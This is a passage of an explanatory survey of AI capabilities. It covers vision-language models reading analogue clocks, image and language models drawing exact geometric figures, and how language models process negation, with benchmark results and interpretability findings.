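The informal Claude experiments also included attempts to improve real clock readings by changing the hands. With two long, thin hands, both models read only 29 of 50 clocks correctly, so short hour hands were not the whole problem. Opus read 3:00 as 12:15 in all five attempts, again swapping the hands. When the experimenter made the hour hand red and wider, made the minute hand blue, and told the models which was which, Sonnet got 43 right and Opus 38, and the swaps essentially disappeared.

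Most of the remaining errors came from the last step, converting angles to a time. Both models tended to read 7:45 as 8:45 and 11:40 as 12:40. At 7:45 the hour hand is at 232.5 degrees, and dividing that by 30 gives 7.75. A model that rounds this to the nearest numeral, without first subtracting the part of the angle due to the minutes, answers 8. The models could state the correct rule when asked. A reminder in the prompt fixed several of these errors, but then both models read 1:15 as 12:15 every time. Sonnet's total fell from 43 to 41 and Opus's rose from 38 to 40. The tests were repeated attempts at only ten clock times, so the percentages may not hold for other times. Still, the colour experiment separates the swaps from the conversion errors fairly convincingly.

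The second hand seems to matter less. Removing it didn't improve the models' readings, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Most AI struggles to read clocks and calendars*.

### When quick answers beat reasoning

On the late-2025 ClockBench leaderboard, the reasoning versions of Qwen3-VL and GPT-5 strangely scored lower than the quicker versions. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 235B Instruct, which answers directly, scored 39.4 percent, while the Thinking version, which reasons first, scored 14.4 percent. GPT-5 Chat, the quick version of GPT-5, scored 32.8 percent, while GPT-5 High and GPT-5 Pro, which reason at length, each scored 11.1 percent.

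Stanford HAI's chart of the official leaderboard from March 2026 shows the same two scores for Qwen. It omits GPT-5 Chat, although it includes several models that scored much lower, so the comparison within GPT-5 is less certain.

The Qwen result is hard to explain if the main difficulty is working out the time from correctly perceived hands, because written reasoning should help with that. It fits better with an error in perceiving or describing the picture. Once a model has written that the short hand points at 4, further reasoning builds on that statement. However, Thinking and Instruct were also trained differently, and the training for reasoning may have weakened Thinking's use of images. The scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

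The pattern also didn't last. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 led with 50.6 percent at its high reasoning setting. GPT-5.2 had scored 15 percent at the setting of the same name. Both models used reasoning, so its presence alone doesn't explain the improvement.

### Better vision or more clocks

A jump that large within one company's models suggests a specific change, and an obvious candidate is more clocks in the training data. Photographs of clocks are common, but they show a narrow range of times because advertisers like to set watches to 10:10. This habit also affects image generators. In *It's Always 10:10*, Cazzaniga (2026) asked 52 text-to-image models for pictures of three clocks without specifying a time, and in 67 percent of the pictures all three clocks showed 10:10.

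Training on clocks can help models read them. *Molmo and PixMo* (2024) introduced Molmo, an open model whose training data included a collection of clock images, which most published training sets lack. The skill carried over to clock photographs that differed greatly from the training images. Molmo read these far better than the other vision-language models in the comparison, including commercial ones, though not as well as a system built only to read clocks.

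General ability with images seems to matter less. In early 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 84 and 88 percent on MMMU, a test of college-level questions about pictures and diagrams. Stanford HAI lists their ClockBench scores as 32.2, 15 and 8.9 percent, respectively. If general image ability determined clock reading, these scores should be closer together. This evidence is only suggestive because MMMU also tests knowledge, and companies rarely publish enough about their training data to settle the question.

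Stanford HAI interprets Fu and colleagues' work differently, attributing the problem less to a lack of data than to how models combine visual cues. The model improved only slightly on thin-handed clocks after seeing 300 examples of them, which supports this view. But 300 images is a small amount of training, and a model can also learn from examples how to combine cues. The two explanations are probably compatible, since a model trained on too few clocks may learn a shortcut, such as "the thick hand is the hour hand", that fails when the hands change.

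ClockBench includes such varied designs that a model probably couldn't score 66.7 percent by reading only standard clock faces. Gauges are a harder test of whether the gains extend to other instruments, because they have different scales and their needles don't follow the rules of clock hands. *Lost in Motion* (Fu, Santos-Martín and colleagues, April 2026), which shares some authors with the GPT-4.1 study, tested GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.3 Instant and two Gemini 3 models on videos of circular, linear and Vernier gauges, and found their readings too unreliable for safety-critical monitoring. GPT-5.4 was then the best model on ClockBench, but it still couldn't read gauges dependably. Some of the difficulty may come from the motion, since a moving needle is harder to read than a still one.

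## Drawing exact geometric figures

Drawing a figure is the reverse of reading a clock, because the model has to produce exact angles and lengths instead of measuring them. Few people can draw an exact equilateral triangle freehand, but students learn to construct one with a compass. A fair comparison with people therefore depends on which tools the model has.

AI systems draw in three main ways. A text-to-image model produces pixels. A language model can write a program that draws at coordinates the model chose. It can also send construction commands to a geometry engine, which calculates the coordinates.

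### One triangle, three ways

Suppose the task is to draw an equilateral triangle on the segment from A = (0, 0) to B = (300, 0), with one unit per pixel. The third corner belongs at

$$C = (150,\ 150\sqrt{3}) \approx (150,\ 259.81).$$

Many text-to-image models are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture over many small steps. The main problem is that no step calculates the position of C or compares the three sides. The pixel grid matters less, since rounding C to the nearest pixel moves it by only a fifth of a pixel. If C ends up ten pixels too low, the two new sides are 291 pixels long and the angles at A and B are 59 degrees. The result still looks like an equilateral triangle, so training on example pictures probably does little to correct the error.

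The same weakness affects ordinary scenes. *Can Diffusion Models Learn Hidden Inter-Feature Rules Behind Images?* (2025) describes generated images in which shadows don't match the sun's position and reflections don't match the toys in front of the mirror. A model that had perfectly learned the distribution of real images would get these right, but current models only approximate that distribution.

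In a program, the language model has to supply the coordinates of C. If it writes (150, 259.81), the new sides are within 0.003 units of 300, and if it writes the formula with √3, the computer evaluates it to about 15 digits. But nothing in the program requires the sides to be equal. If the model wrote (150, 300), the program would run without an error and draw two sides of about 335. The figure's exactness depends on the model working out the coordinates correctly, which gets harder when a figure has many points that depend on each other.

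With construction commands, the model doesn't need √3 at all. Kim, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *GeoBuildBench*, define a small language for such commands. In it, the first construction in Euclid's *Elements* takes three lines:

```
circle : A B -> c1
circle : B A -> c2
intersect : c1 c2 -> C D
```

The first line makes a circle centred at A that passes through B, and the second makes one centred at B that passes through A. The third finds the two points where the circles cross, either of which can be the third corner, C. Because C lies on both circles, AC and BC both equal AB. The engine rounds its numbers slightly, but the construction makes the sides equal wherever A and B are.

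The engine draws whatever figure the model specifies, even if it is the wrong one. If the second circle had a radius of 200, the engine would draw a triangle with sides of 300, 300 and 200 just as precisely.

A figure can also be inexact because the software enforces a stated relation loosely. In *GeoLoom* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model lists the constraints and a program adjusts the points at random until the worst deviation is below 5 percent. A triangle with sides of 300, 290 and 290 could therefore pass as equilateral. GeoLoom's figures nevertheless followed the constraints more closely than those of the image models in the comparison, which often broke them.

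### Uncomputed answers and imprecise drawings

The benchmark *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, October 2026) compares image models with language models that draw by writing code. It contains 801 prompts, in nine areas, that are difficult for image models. Under the strict measure, a picture passes only if it meets every hard requirement in its prompt. For most prompts, a vision-language model first marks the relevant objects with boxes or lines, and a program then counts and measures. On 117 questions that needed such marks, using them raised agreement with human judgments from 68.4 to 91.5 percent.

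The table shows strict scores out of 100 in six of the areas and overall. For the third column, OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote each prompt before the image model GPT-Image-2.5 received it. For the fourth, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code to draw the picture itself.

| Area | GPT-Image-2.5 | GPT-Image-2.5, rewritten prompts | GPT-5.6 Sol, code | Nano Banana Pro | GPT-6 Astra, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
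| Latent computation | 6.5 | 55.8 | 53.3 | 38.1 | 58.4 |
| Text fidelity | 30.4 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 41.5 | 65.4 |
| Physical consistency | 8.1 | 25.0 | 27.7 | 13.1 | 25.6 |
| Quantity and precision | 13.2 | 24.3 | 31.6 | 17.1 | 40.8 |
| Symbolic systems | 20.5 | 30.4 | 42.3 | 25.6 | 45.5 |
| Spatial and 3D reasoning | 18.4 | 12.5 | 28.2 | 11.2 | 26.7 |
| All nine areas | 14.9 | 33.0 | 37.5 | 23.9 | 40.5 |

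Google's Nano Banana Pro was the best image model given the original prompts, but GPT-6 Astra scored much higher with code. The GPT-5.6 Sol columns are better evidence about the cause of this gap, because they compare two ways of drawing with the same language model.

Latent computation covers prompts that leave out a result the picture depends on. For example, one prompt described a tap that fills a cup at 3 millilitres per second for 8 seconds. A rewriter can replace this with a cup containing 24 millilitres, so the image model has nothing to calculate. With rewritten prompts, GPT-Image-2.5's score rose from 6.5 to 55.8, about as high as GPT-5.6 Sol's score with code. The image model itself hadn't changed, so in most of its failures in this area, it could draw the result but hadn't worked it out.

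The researchers gave the cup prompt as an example of what to avoid, because a language model can easily remove the difficulty. The large gain suggests that many similar prompts got into the benchmark anyway. More detailed wording alone doesn't explain the gain, since PromptEnhancer-32B, a model built to improve image prompts, raised the score only to 15.2.

Rewriting the prompts didn't help with spatial and 3D reasoning. The strict score fell from 18.4 to 12.5, though a second run with the original prompts scored 16.5, so part of the fall may be chance. A score that gives partial credit barely changed, from 34.6 to 34.3. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 28.2 with code, so the drawing method seems to matter more here than the wording of the prompt. In quantity and precision, rewriting the prompts helped, but writing code helped more.

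Rewriting can't fix an image model's errors in placing shapes, as one of the researchers' sample prompts shows. The prompt asks for a technical drawing of a plate 300 units wide and 200 high, and gives the size and position of every hole and slot, so there is nothing left to compute. A program can copy the numbers directly, while an image model has to turn them into positions in a picture. The gap between the large central circle and the slot on either side is only 4 units, so an error of just over 1 percent of the plate's width would make them touch.

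The comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of code. Hu, Bell and Zheng kept prompts that five image models tended to fail, but didn't screen them with a coding model. The coding models could also search the web, which helps with prompts about real places or current facts. Neither problem easily explains why rewriting prompts helped so much with latent computation but not with spatial reasoning. Both coding models scored 4.61 for visual quality on a ten-point scale, below GPT-Image-2.5's 5.51.

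### Progress between releases

Newer image models do better. OpenAI's overall strict score rose from 5.2 for GPT-Image-1 to 6.0 for GPT-Image-1.5, 10.2 for GPT-Image-2 and 14.9 for GPT-Image-2.5. Google's rose from 5.5 for the original Nano Banana to 23.9 for Nano Banana Pro, although the later Nano Banana 2, based on a lighter model, scored 12.4. ByteDance's Seedream went from 3.0 in version 4.5 to 15.1 in version 5.0 Pro.

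Between GPT-Image-1 and GPT-Image-2.5, OpenAI's image models improved more at drawing than at working out what to draw. Their spatial reasoning score rose from 1.3 to 18.4, while their latent computation score rose only from 2.9 to 6.5.

Some of the apparent progress comes from how the researchers chose the prompts. They screened them with five models, including GPT-Image-2 and Seedream 4.5, and this lowered those two models' scores relative to their successors'. *MathGen* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested mathematical pictures without this kind of screening and also found large gains. On 350 plain diagrams, accuracy rose from 22.9 percent for Nano Banana to 53.7 percent for Nano Banana Pro, and from 30.9 percent for GPT-Image-1 to 39.1 percent for GPT-Image-1.5. On angles, Nano Banana scored 8 percent and Nano Banana Pro scored 54 percent. Scripts checked the pictures and agreed with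 human judgments 95.4 percent of the time.

Liu and colleagues also classified two models' errors as conceptual or numerical. In plane geometry, FLUX-2-Pro made ten conceptual errors and the stronger Nano Banana Pro made only one. In counting, nearly all errors were numerical, with 33 from FLUX-2-Pro and 17 from Nano Banana Pro. Nano Banana Pro usually drew the right kind of picture but often got the quantity wrong.

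The improvement doesn't yet transfer well to new settings. Liu and colleagues rewrote 70 of the problems as realistic scenes with the same mathematical requirements. Nano Banana Pro's accuracy on these problems fell from 42.9 to 32.9 percent, and GPT-Image-1.5's from 38.6 to 18.6 percent.

### Olympiad diagrams in code

Language models also struggle to draw geometric figures when they write code instead of producing pixels. In *Solving Is Not Drawing*, Peng, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave five models 954 geometry problems from mathematics competitions. The models had to write each diagram in Asymptote, a programming language for technical drawings. On average, only 36.14 percent of the programs compiled, meaning they ran and produced a picture. No model averaged more than 53.2 out of 100 for fidelity to a human-made diagram.

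The researchers compare these results with scores of 87 to 100 percent on AIME 2025, a math competition. They conclude that a model that can reason mathematically can't necessarily construct accurate diagrams. The gap between the two abilities is probably real, but the experiment doesn't measure it well.

The solving scores come from company reports and other publications, and the score cited for GPT-5.4-mini is for the GPT-5 line in general. The test covers only a small part of what the benchmark covers. The models were mostly small or mid-range, such as GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-lite, and each had one attempt per diagram.

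Compile errors make the results harder to interpret. A missing bracket or a wrong function name can keep a program from compiling even if the model has planned the figure correctly. Models have probably seen much less Asymptote than Python, and in this test they couldn't read the error message and try again. Gemini 3.1 Flash-lite's programs compiled 59 percent of the time and GPT-5.4-mini's about 21 percent. These rates may depend more on the models' knowledge of Asymptote than on their grasp of geometry.

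The fidelity scores are a more direct measure, but they also have flaws. They evidently exclude programs that failed to compile, since GPT-5.4-mini averaged 37.9 in a setting where only 21.7 percent of its programs compiled. Each model's average therefore covers a different set of problems. GPT-5.4-mini was also the judge, and it compared each picture with a single reference diagram. A correct figure could lose points for having different proportions or for lacking the extra lines that the reference solution uses.

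One result suggests that the models have difficulty with the drawing itself. When Peng and colleagues gave the models the full written solution, their code looked more like the reference code, but every model's fidelity score fell slightly. If the models had mainly failed to understand the problem, the solution should have helped. This comparison is also weakened because the set of programs that compiled changed.

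### Drawing through a geometry engine

Models do better when the software handles the relations. *GGBench* (Wei, Jia and colleagues, 2025) used 1,411 construction problems to compare image models with language models that wrote commands for GeoGebra, a geometry program. The table shows GPT-4o's ratings of each model's written plan and people's ratings of its drawings, both out of 100.

| Model | Way of drawing | Written plan | Human rating of drawings |
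|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana | Pixels | 58.5 | 45.8 |
| GPT-4o | GeoGebra commands | 59.7 | 23.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | GeoGebra commands | 60.2 | 68.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GeoGebra commands | 61.2 | 72.1 |
| GPT-5 | GeoGebra commands | 62.0 | 83.1 |

The models' plans were about equally good, but their drawings varied widely in quality. Nano Banana, for example, could describe a construction almost as well as GPT-5 but drew it much worse. Access to GeoGebra wasn't enough, because a model must also know how to use it. GPT-4o's commands passed the execution test only 8 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for GPT-5's. GPT-5 may have had an unfair advantage because the researchers used it to write the reference solutions.

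*GGBench* also gives a reason to doubt low scores from automatic judges. GPT-4o rated GPT-5's drawings at 57.1 overall, while people using the same criteria rated them at 83.1. GPT-4o ranked models in much the same order as people, but it scored the best ones too low. The fidelity scores in *Solving Is Not Drawing* may be too low for a similar reason, though that paper used a different judge.

In *GeoBuildBench*, models got up to five attempts to draw each of 489 textbook figures, using a command language that the researchers had designed and the prompt explained. After each attempt, the software reported errors, missing objects and violated constraints. GPT-5.1 completed 78.9 percent of the figures and Gemini 3 Flash 75.3 percent, usually in one or two attempts. An unfamiliar language is therefore not a major obstacle for a strong model that gets instructions and feedback, although these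 figures were also easier than olympiad diagrams.

Seeing their own drawings helped the models little. The open model Qwen3-VL-235B completed 42.2 percent of the figures with images of its work and 39.1 percent without them, while Llama 3.2 90B did slightly better without them. For these two models, most of the useful feedback probably came from the written reports. Most remaining failures involved missing objects or violated constraints, and the most common coding error was a reference to an object the model hadn't created.

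In *Draw2Think* (Hu, Du and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3 Flash builds figures step by step in GeoGebra. The model chooses an action, such as adding a perpendicular line, and GeoGebra either carries it out or returns an error. The model can also query exact lengths and angles before it continues. A separate program ran 13,254 checks on the finished figures for 256 problems, and 95.9 percent of the checks passed. In 84 percent of the problems, every check passed.

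The failed checks were concentrated in 41 figures, with about 13 in each. Each problem had about 52 checks on average, so if each check had failed independently 4.1 percent of the time, only about 12 percent of the figures would have passed all of them. The concentration is consistent with most figures being entirely correct and a wrong step early in a construction breaking many relations at once. Small random errors, like those image models make, would be spread more evenly.

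The same system also drew mathematical diagrams from an exam for image models. It met every requirement in 68.2 percent of cases, compared with 56.3 percent for Nano Banana 2, the best image model tested. With partial credit, the scores were much closer, at 90.5 and 87.8 percent. The image model met most requirements but more often missed at least one.

### Missing relations or a missing medium

For plane geometry, the evidence favours the second explanation. Strong language models can state that an equilateral triangle has equal sides and name a construction that produces one. Their drawings are accurate when software turns that construction into coordinates. The models may have memorised some constructions, since the standard ones are common in textbooks, but their high success rates on varied problems suggest that memory doesn't explain all of their success.

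A cleaner test would give one model the same problems in all three media. No study here does that, but Li, Lambourne and colleagues (2026) come close for two of them in *Draw It Like Euclid*. They trained two versions of a transformer to draw outlines of machine parts. One drew the final shape directly, and the other first produced construction steps such as offsets and intersections. The second version matched the designer's input more accurately, and its outlines crossed themselves less often. The construction steps therefore help a model decide what to draw, as well as letting software draw it precisely.

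A model can often solve geometry problems with algebra, so its success on them is weak evidence that it has an exact figure in its activations. In *Draw2Think*, using GeoGebra raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on hard solid-geometry problems from 59.9 to 76.3 percent, but lowered it by 3 to 4 points on two sets of textbook problems that the model already solved more than 94 percent of the time. The model seems to have had an easier way to solve the textbook problems than building a figure.

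The cause is less certain for image models because none of these studies looked inside one. An image model might not represent the relation between the sides, or it might represent the relation but fail to draw the sides accordingly. The clock experiments recovered a line's angle from a vision-language model's activations to within about 2.4 degrees, but that model takes pictures as input rather than generating them, and a script that checks angles would detect even an error that small.

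GPT-6 Astra failed nearly three quarters of the spatial prompts in *GenOlympiad* even when it drew with code. It had to draw on a flat canvas without outside software, which meant working out perspective and hidden surfaces itself. The benchmark doesn't show how many of these failures would remain if the model could build the scene in a 3D program and let the program draw it.

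## Negation in language models

A language model usually receives the word "not" intact, as a single token, but has difficulty applying it. In "A robin is not a ...", the model still strongly associates "robin" with "bird", and "not" has to outweigh that association.

In 2020, Allyson Ettinger found that BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words, completed a negated sentence with "bird" as if "not" were absent. Nora Kassner and Hinrich Schütze found similar errors that year with sentences such as "Birds cannot ...", which models completed with "fly". *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites later studies that qualify this result by showing that some models of BERT's type do respond to negation when they have enough context.

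*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) describes a 2023 study of GPT-Neo, GPT-3 and InstructGPT by Truong and colleagues. On six negation benchmarks, larger models were no more sensitive to negation than smaller ones, and sometimes less. Only training models to follow instructions reduced this effect.

### Negated questions in 2026

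Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, inserted "not", "isn't", "never" or "by no means" into questions from six benchmarks. For each question that a model had answered correctly without the negation, they checked whether its answer changed. A model that gives "Madrid" as the capital of Spain should give a different answer to "What is not the capital of Spain?" The table shows how often models changed their answers on three of the benchmarks and on average.

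| Model | Factual questions | Unfinished factual sentences | Questions about an invented world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 66% | 51% | 35% | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55% | 44% | 32% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68% | 45% | 43% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 58% | 31% | 42% | 47% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 41% | 14% | 35% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43% | 14% | 32% | 29% |

In the Gemma 3 family, larger models now do better. But the unfinished sentences closely resemble the tests from 2020, and Claude Sonnet 5 still repeated its original completion about half the time.

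Some of these repetitions may be reasonable. Few people would ask "What is not the capital of Spain?", so a chatbot might treat "not" as a typing error. Yoon and colleagues removed ungrammatical and ambiguous questions but deliberately kept unnatural ones, and they didn't measure how people answer them.

Claude Sonnet 5 handles "not" very well when told how to interpret it. Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, gave models sets of rules and specified an interpretation of negation. In one example, *a* is true if *b* is, *b* is true if *c* is not, *c* is true if *d* is not, and *d* is true if *b* is not. The last three rules contradict each other whether *b* is true or false. One standard interpretation leaves *a* undefined, while another makes it false because no consistent solution makes it true. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every question correctly under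 all four interpretations tested. Three open models scored between 31 and 74 percent, depending on the model and the interpretation.

The wording of a question can also make a model look worse than it is. Hasan and colleagues asked 29 models about simple inferences, and the models mostly answered without writing out their reasoning. One prompt stated that Savir must be at a party and asked whether it was incorrect that Savir would probably be there. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 78.5 percent of the time when questions used "incorrect" or "invalid", but 17.5 percent when they used "not correct" or "not valid". For Claude Opus 4.7, the scores were 78.1 and 20.8 percent.

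The researchers point out that "Is it not correct that ...?" can be a request for agreement. On that reading, right and wrong answers swap, so the two low scores would become about 82.5 and 79.2 percent. These nearly match the scores for "incorrect", so the models probably read the question as many people would. With clearer wording, a smaller drop remains. Across all 29 models, accuracy was 71 percent for "Is it true that ...?" and 58 percent for "Is it false that ...?"

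None of these studies tests scope directly by comparing "not all" with "none". "Should not" is similarly ambiguous, though it usually means that an action is prohibited, not just that it isn't required. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) asked 16 models whether they agreed that people in moral dilemmas "should" or "should not" take some action. Four small open models agreed with "should" 24 percent of the time and with "should not" 23 percent of the time. Someone who considers the action optional could consistently reject both statements, but human coders found only one such judgment in 198 responses. The small models' answers look much as they would if "not" were missing, but a general tendency to disagree would produce the same numbers.

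The scope of a negation isn't always clear to people either. Three members of Yoon's team judged whether the negation in a question applied to the whole original statement, and all three agreed in only 77 percent of cases. They disagreed most about "never", which can also refer to time.

### Telling a model what not to do

A prohibition is harder to follow when it rules out the most natural answer. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave Qwen2.5-7B 2,500 prompts that called for one word, such as "The capital of France is ...", and told it not to use the expected word. Rana first measured $P_0$, the probability of that word without the prohibition. The average rate of violations roughly followed

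$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,2.95-2.76P_0}}.$$

This gives about 5 percent when the model would almost never have used the word anyway, and about 45 percent when it would almost certainly have used it. Individual prompts varied widely around the curve.

In Rana's experiment, most failures looked more like weak suppression of the forbidden word than like priming, the popular explanation that naming a word makes a model more likely to use it. The prohibition raised the word's probability in 27 percent of failures and 13 percent of successes. Among prompts where $P_0$ was at least 0.8, the instruction lowered the word's probability by an average of 0.90 in successes and 0.19 in failures. Part of this gap follows from the definition of failure, since a model that uses the word must have given it a fairly high probability.

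Written reasoning seems to help models avoid forbidden words. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had models play an Italian version of Taboo, in which players describe a word without using a list of related words. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b followed the rules on 97.4 percent of cards with reasoning and 72.2 percent without it. The smaller Gemma 3 4B followed them on 91.2 percent without a separate reasoning stage, so size alone doesn't determine how well a model follows the rules.

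*Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that models followed instructions 9.3 percentage points less often when the instructions conflicted with the models' usual coding patterns. It suggests that "use X" is easier to follow than "do not use Y" because the second requires the model to suppress a pattern that the task has already activated. The compliance figures from Rana and from Candussio and colleagues are for small open models, so they don't establish how often a frontier model breaks a simple prohibition.

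### How "not an amphibian" becomes "dog"

Zhou and colleagues looked inside open models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters as the models completed sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a ...". They compared two hypotheses, suppression and construction. The suppression hypothesis is that the model activates animals in general and then lowers the activation of amphibians. The construction hypothesis is that it builds a representation of "not an amphibian", which might resemble "mammal", and uses that to promote an answer such as "dog".

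The researchers scored the model as correct on a prompt if it preferred a chosen right answer to a chosen wrong one, here "dog" to "frog". Guessing would score 50 percent. The table shows accuracy on 648 pairs of prompts, first without "not" and then with it. For the last column, the researchers blocked late attention at the position where the model predicts its answer.

| Model | Without "not" | With "not" | With "not", late attention blocked |
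|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.2% | 50.5% | 67.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 96.3% | 45.2% | 65.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 65.4% |
| Qwen 3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 66.1% |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 68.7% |

Adding "not" moved the models' preference in the right direction in at least 95 percent of pairs, so they did not ignore the word, even though their scores were near 50 percent. If "frog" leads "dog" by five points without "not" and by one point with it, the word has had a large effect, but the model still prefers the wrong answer.

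To block late attention, Zhou and colleagues let the last position attend only to itself and to the first token, which carries no content, from a chosen layer onwards (layer 17 of 32 in Llama). The gain in accuracy shows that attention in those layers helped promote "frog". The researchers call this a shortcut because it follows the association between "amphibian" and "frog" without accounting for "not". In the list experiments, late layers also replaced some correct counts with wrong ones, though mainly through MLP blocks.

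The shortcut explains only part of the failure, since about a third of the answers remained wrong. The reported gain is also probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the best layer for each model using the same prompts they used to measure accuracy.

They then traced how Llama gets the answer right:

1. In the early layers, attention copies information about "not" to the position of "amphibian". By layer 4, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the activations there whether the prompt contained "not".
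2. Around layer 14, attention carries information about the whole phrase to the last position. Blocking attention there sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts.
3. Later MLP blocks turn this information into an answer.

The evidence for construction comes from applying the logit lens to the attention outputs in the middle layers. When the prompt contained "not gas", these outputs promoted "solid", and for "not in Asia" they promoted "America". A language model used as an annotator identified at least one alternative of this kind among the ten most promoted words in more than 80 percent of examples. It identified words for the negated concept among the most suppressed in just over 30 percent. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models use both construction and suppression, with construction dominant.

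That ranking is less certain than the finding that both processes occur. The annotator could look for a match among ten words in each of several layers, and far more words fit "not in Asia" than "in Asia". The study doesn't report how often matches would occur by chance. Counting examples also doesn't measure how much each process contributes to the final answer.

Rana's results seem to conflict with the shortcut account. In Qwen2.5-7B, late attention pushed against the forbidden word and MLP blocks pushed towards it. A difference in the prompts may explain the conflict. Rana's prompts contain the forbidden word, so an attention head can attend to it and suppress it. Zhou and colleagues' prompt doesn't contain "frog", so the only related word a head can attend to is "amphibian".

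### How "Madrid" becomes "Paris"

Yoon and colleagues offer a different account, based mainly on Gemma 3 12B. They studied prompts on which the model successfully changed its answer, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", which it answered with "Paris".

Here too, "not" acts mostly through other words. Its effect passes to the words that specify the kind of answer, such as "the capital of", and then to the last position. The resulting change in activations there is similar for very different questions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.85 to the mean change. Subtracting this mean change restored the original answer in up to 48.6 percent of cases. The researchers call the change a negation signal. It seems to indicate to later layers that the answer should differ, without specifying a replacement.

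In those layers, attention heads that normally retrieve "Madrid" then attend less to "Spain", while other heads strengthen the general category, so the answer is still a city. Certain MLP neurons in the same layers promote particular members of that category, such as "Paris", and usually the same ones whatever the original answer was.

Restoring five of the heads and 256 of the neurons to their states without "not" undid about 35 percent of the shift in preference, compared with 2 percent for random components. These components therefore matter but account for only part of the process. Doubling the neurons' response to "not" mainly suppressed the original answer ("Madrid") rather than promoting the alternative ("Paris"). It made the original answer about 3,900 times less likely on average, and the alternative about three times less likely.

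When the model wrongly repeated its answer, the same changes occurred, but more weakly. One head's attention to words such as "Spain" fell from 36 to 9 percent when the model succeeded, but only from 38 to 17 percent when it failed. Doubling the neurons' response changed 41 percent of the repeated answers. Models also repeated answers more often when they had been more confident in them. These results are consistent with the correction being too weak, although the researchers found no evidence that the heads they examined supported the original answer more strongly when the model failed.

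Yoon and colleagues used this diagnosis to train the model. If $z$ is its list of scores for possible next tokens without "not" and $z_{\text{neg}}$ is the list with it, the training target is

$$\tilde z = z + \beta\,(z_{\text{neg}} - z), \qquad \beta \ge 1.$$

With $\beta = 1$, the training target is the model's existing response to the negated question. A larger $\beta$ exaggerates the effect of "not" until another answer ranks first, and the method requires a wider margin when the model was originally more confident. Training on factual questions raised the share of changed answers from 58 to 97 percent on new questions of that kind and from 47 to 85 percent on the other five benchmarks. Because the target comes from the model's own response, these gains are good evidence that the model already had a useful representation of negation but applied it too weakly.

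### One sentence under both accounts

The two accounts differ on how a model completes "An animal that is not an amphibian is a ...". In Zhou and colleagues' account, the model combines "not" and "amphibian" into something like "mammal", which leads to "dog". It fails when attention in later layers separately promotes "frog". In Yoon and colleagues' account, "not" weakens the retrieval of "frog" but leaves the category "animal" in place, and the model produces "dog" because it is a default answer for that category. The model fails when "not" does not weaken the retrieval enough, or when the default answer is itself the one to avoid.

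The two explanations differ most clearly on whether the replacement depends on what the sentence excludes. Changing "amphibian" to "mammal" would test this. A model that constructs "not a mammal" should switch to an answer like "frog", while one that relies on a default answer should often still answer "dog".

Yoon and colleagues found some evidence that models favour particular answers. In 42 of 44 combinations of model and benchmark, models changed their answer less often when the original answer was also their most common answer to negated questions of that type. But repeating an answer makes it more common, so part of this pattern may be circular.

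Activation patching would be a stronger test. Researchers could take the attention output around layer 14 of Llama for "not a mammal" and insert it while the model processes "not an amphibian". If that output contains a constructed meaning, the answer should move towards a non-mammal. If it contains only a general negation signal, the answer should barely change. To study the failures, they could block late attention on Yoon and colleagues' questions and see whether "Madrid" disappears.

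Each account may be right about the prompts its study used. "Not a gas" has a natural positive meaning, since most everyday things that aren't gases are solids or liquids. "Not the capital of Spain" fits almost every city, so there is little positive meaning to construct. The studies also used different versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one before instruction tuning and one after. Only a test of both kinds of prompt on the same version would show whether the prompts or the model versions explain the different findings.

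### How people process "not"

According to a classic account in psychology, people first represent a negated statement without the "not" and then reject or revise it. Herbert Clark and William Chase developed this idea in 1972 by studying how people compare sentences with pictures. In 1983, Ira Fischler and colleagues recorded brain activity while people read sentences such as "A robin is not a bird". The early response to the last word depended on how well it went with "robin", not on whether the sentence was true. People therefore show a brief version of BERT's error but then correct it.

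Critics argue that the stages need not be separate. Mante Nieuwland and Gina Kuperberg (2008) found that when the context made a negated sentence natural, the brain's response immediately reflected whether the sentence was true. Arianna Zuanazzi and colleagues (2024) found that negation weakens the brain's representation of an adjective instead of turning it into the opposite. Zhou and colleagues cite that study in support of construction, but its main result seems closer to suppression.

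In the two-stage account of human negation, people use the original answer to work out what to exclude. Yoon and colleagues say their models instead retrieve that answer less. This contrast depends on which theory of human negation is right, and it may not hold for every model or task. When Qwen2.5-7B obeyed Rana's prohibitions, the logit lens showed the forbidden word gaining probability until about layer 25 and then losing it, which looks more like forming an answer and then rejecting it than retrieving it less.

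Human experiments also give reason to expect more than one mechanism. In 2004, Ruth Mayo and colleagues found that people more readily convert a negated description such as "not guilty" into an affirmative one when a word like "innocent" is available. Otherwise, they tend to keep the original idea and mark it as false. Language models may process "not a gas" and "not the capital of Spain" differently for a similar reason.

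## Negation in image-text models and robots

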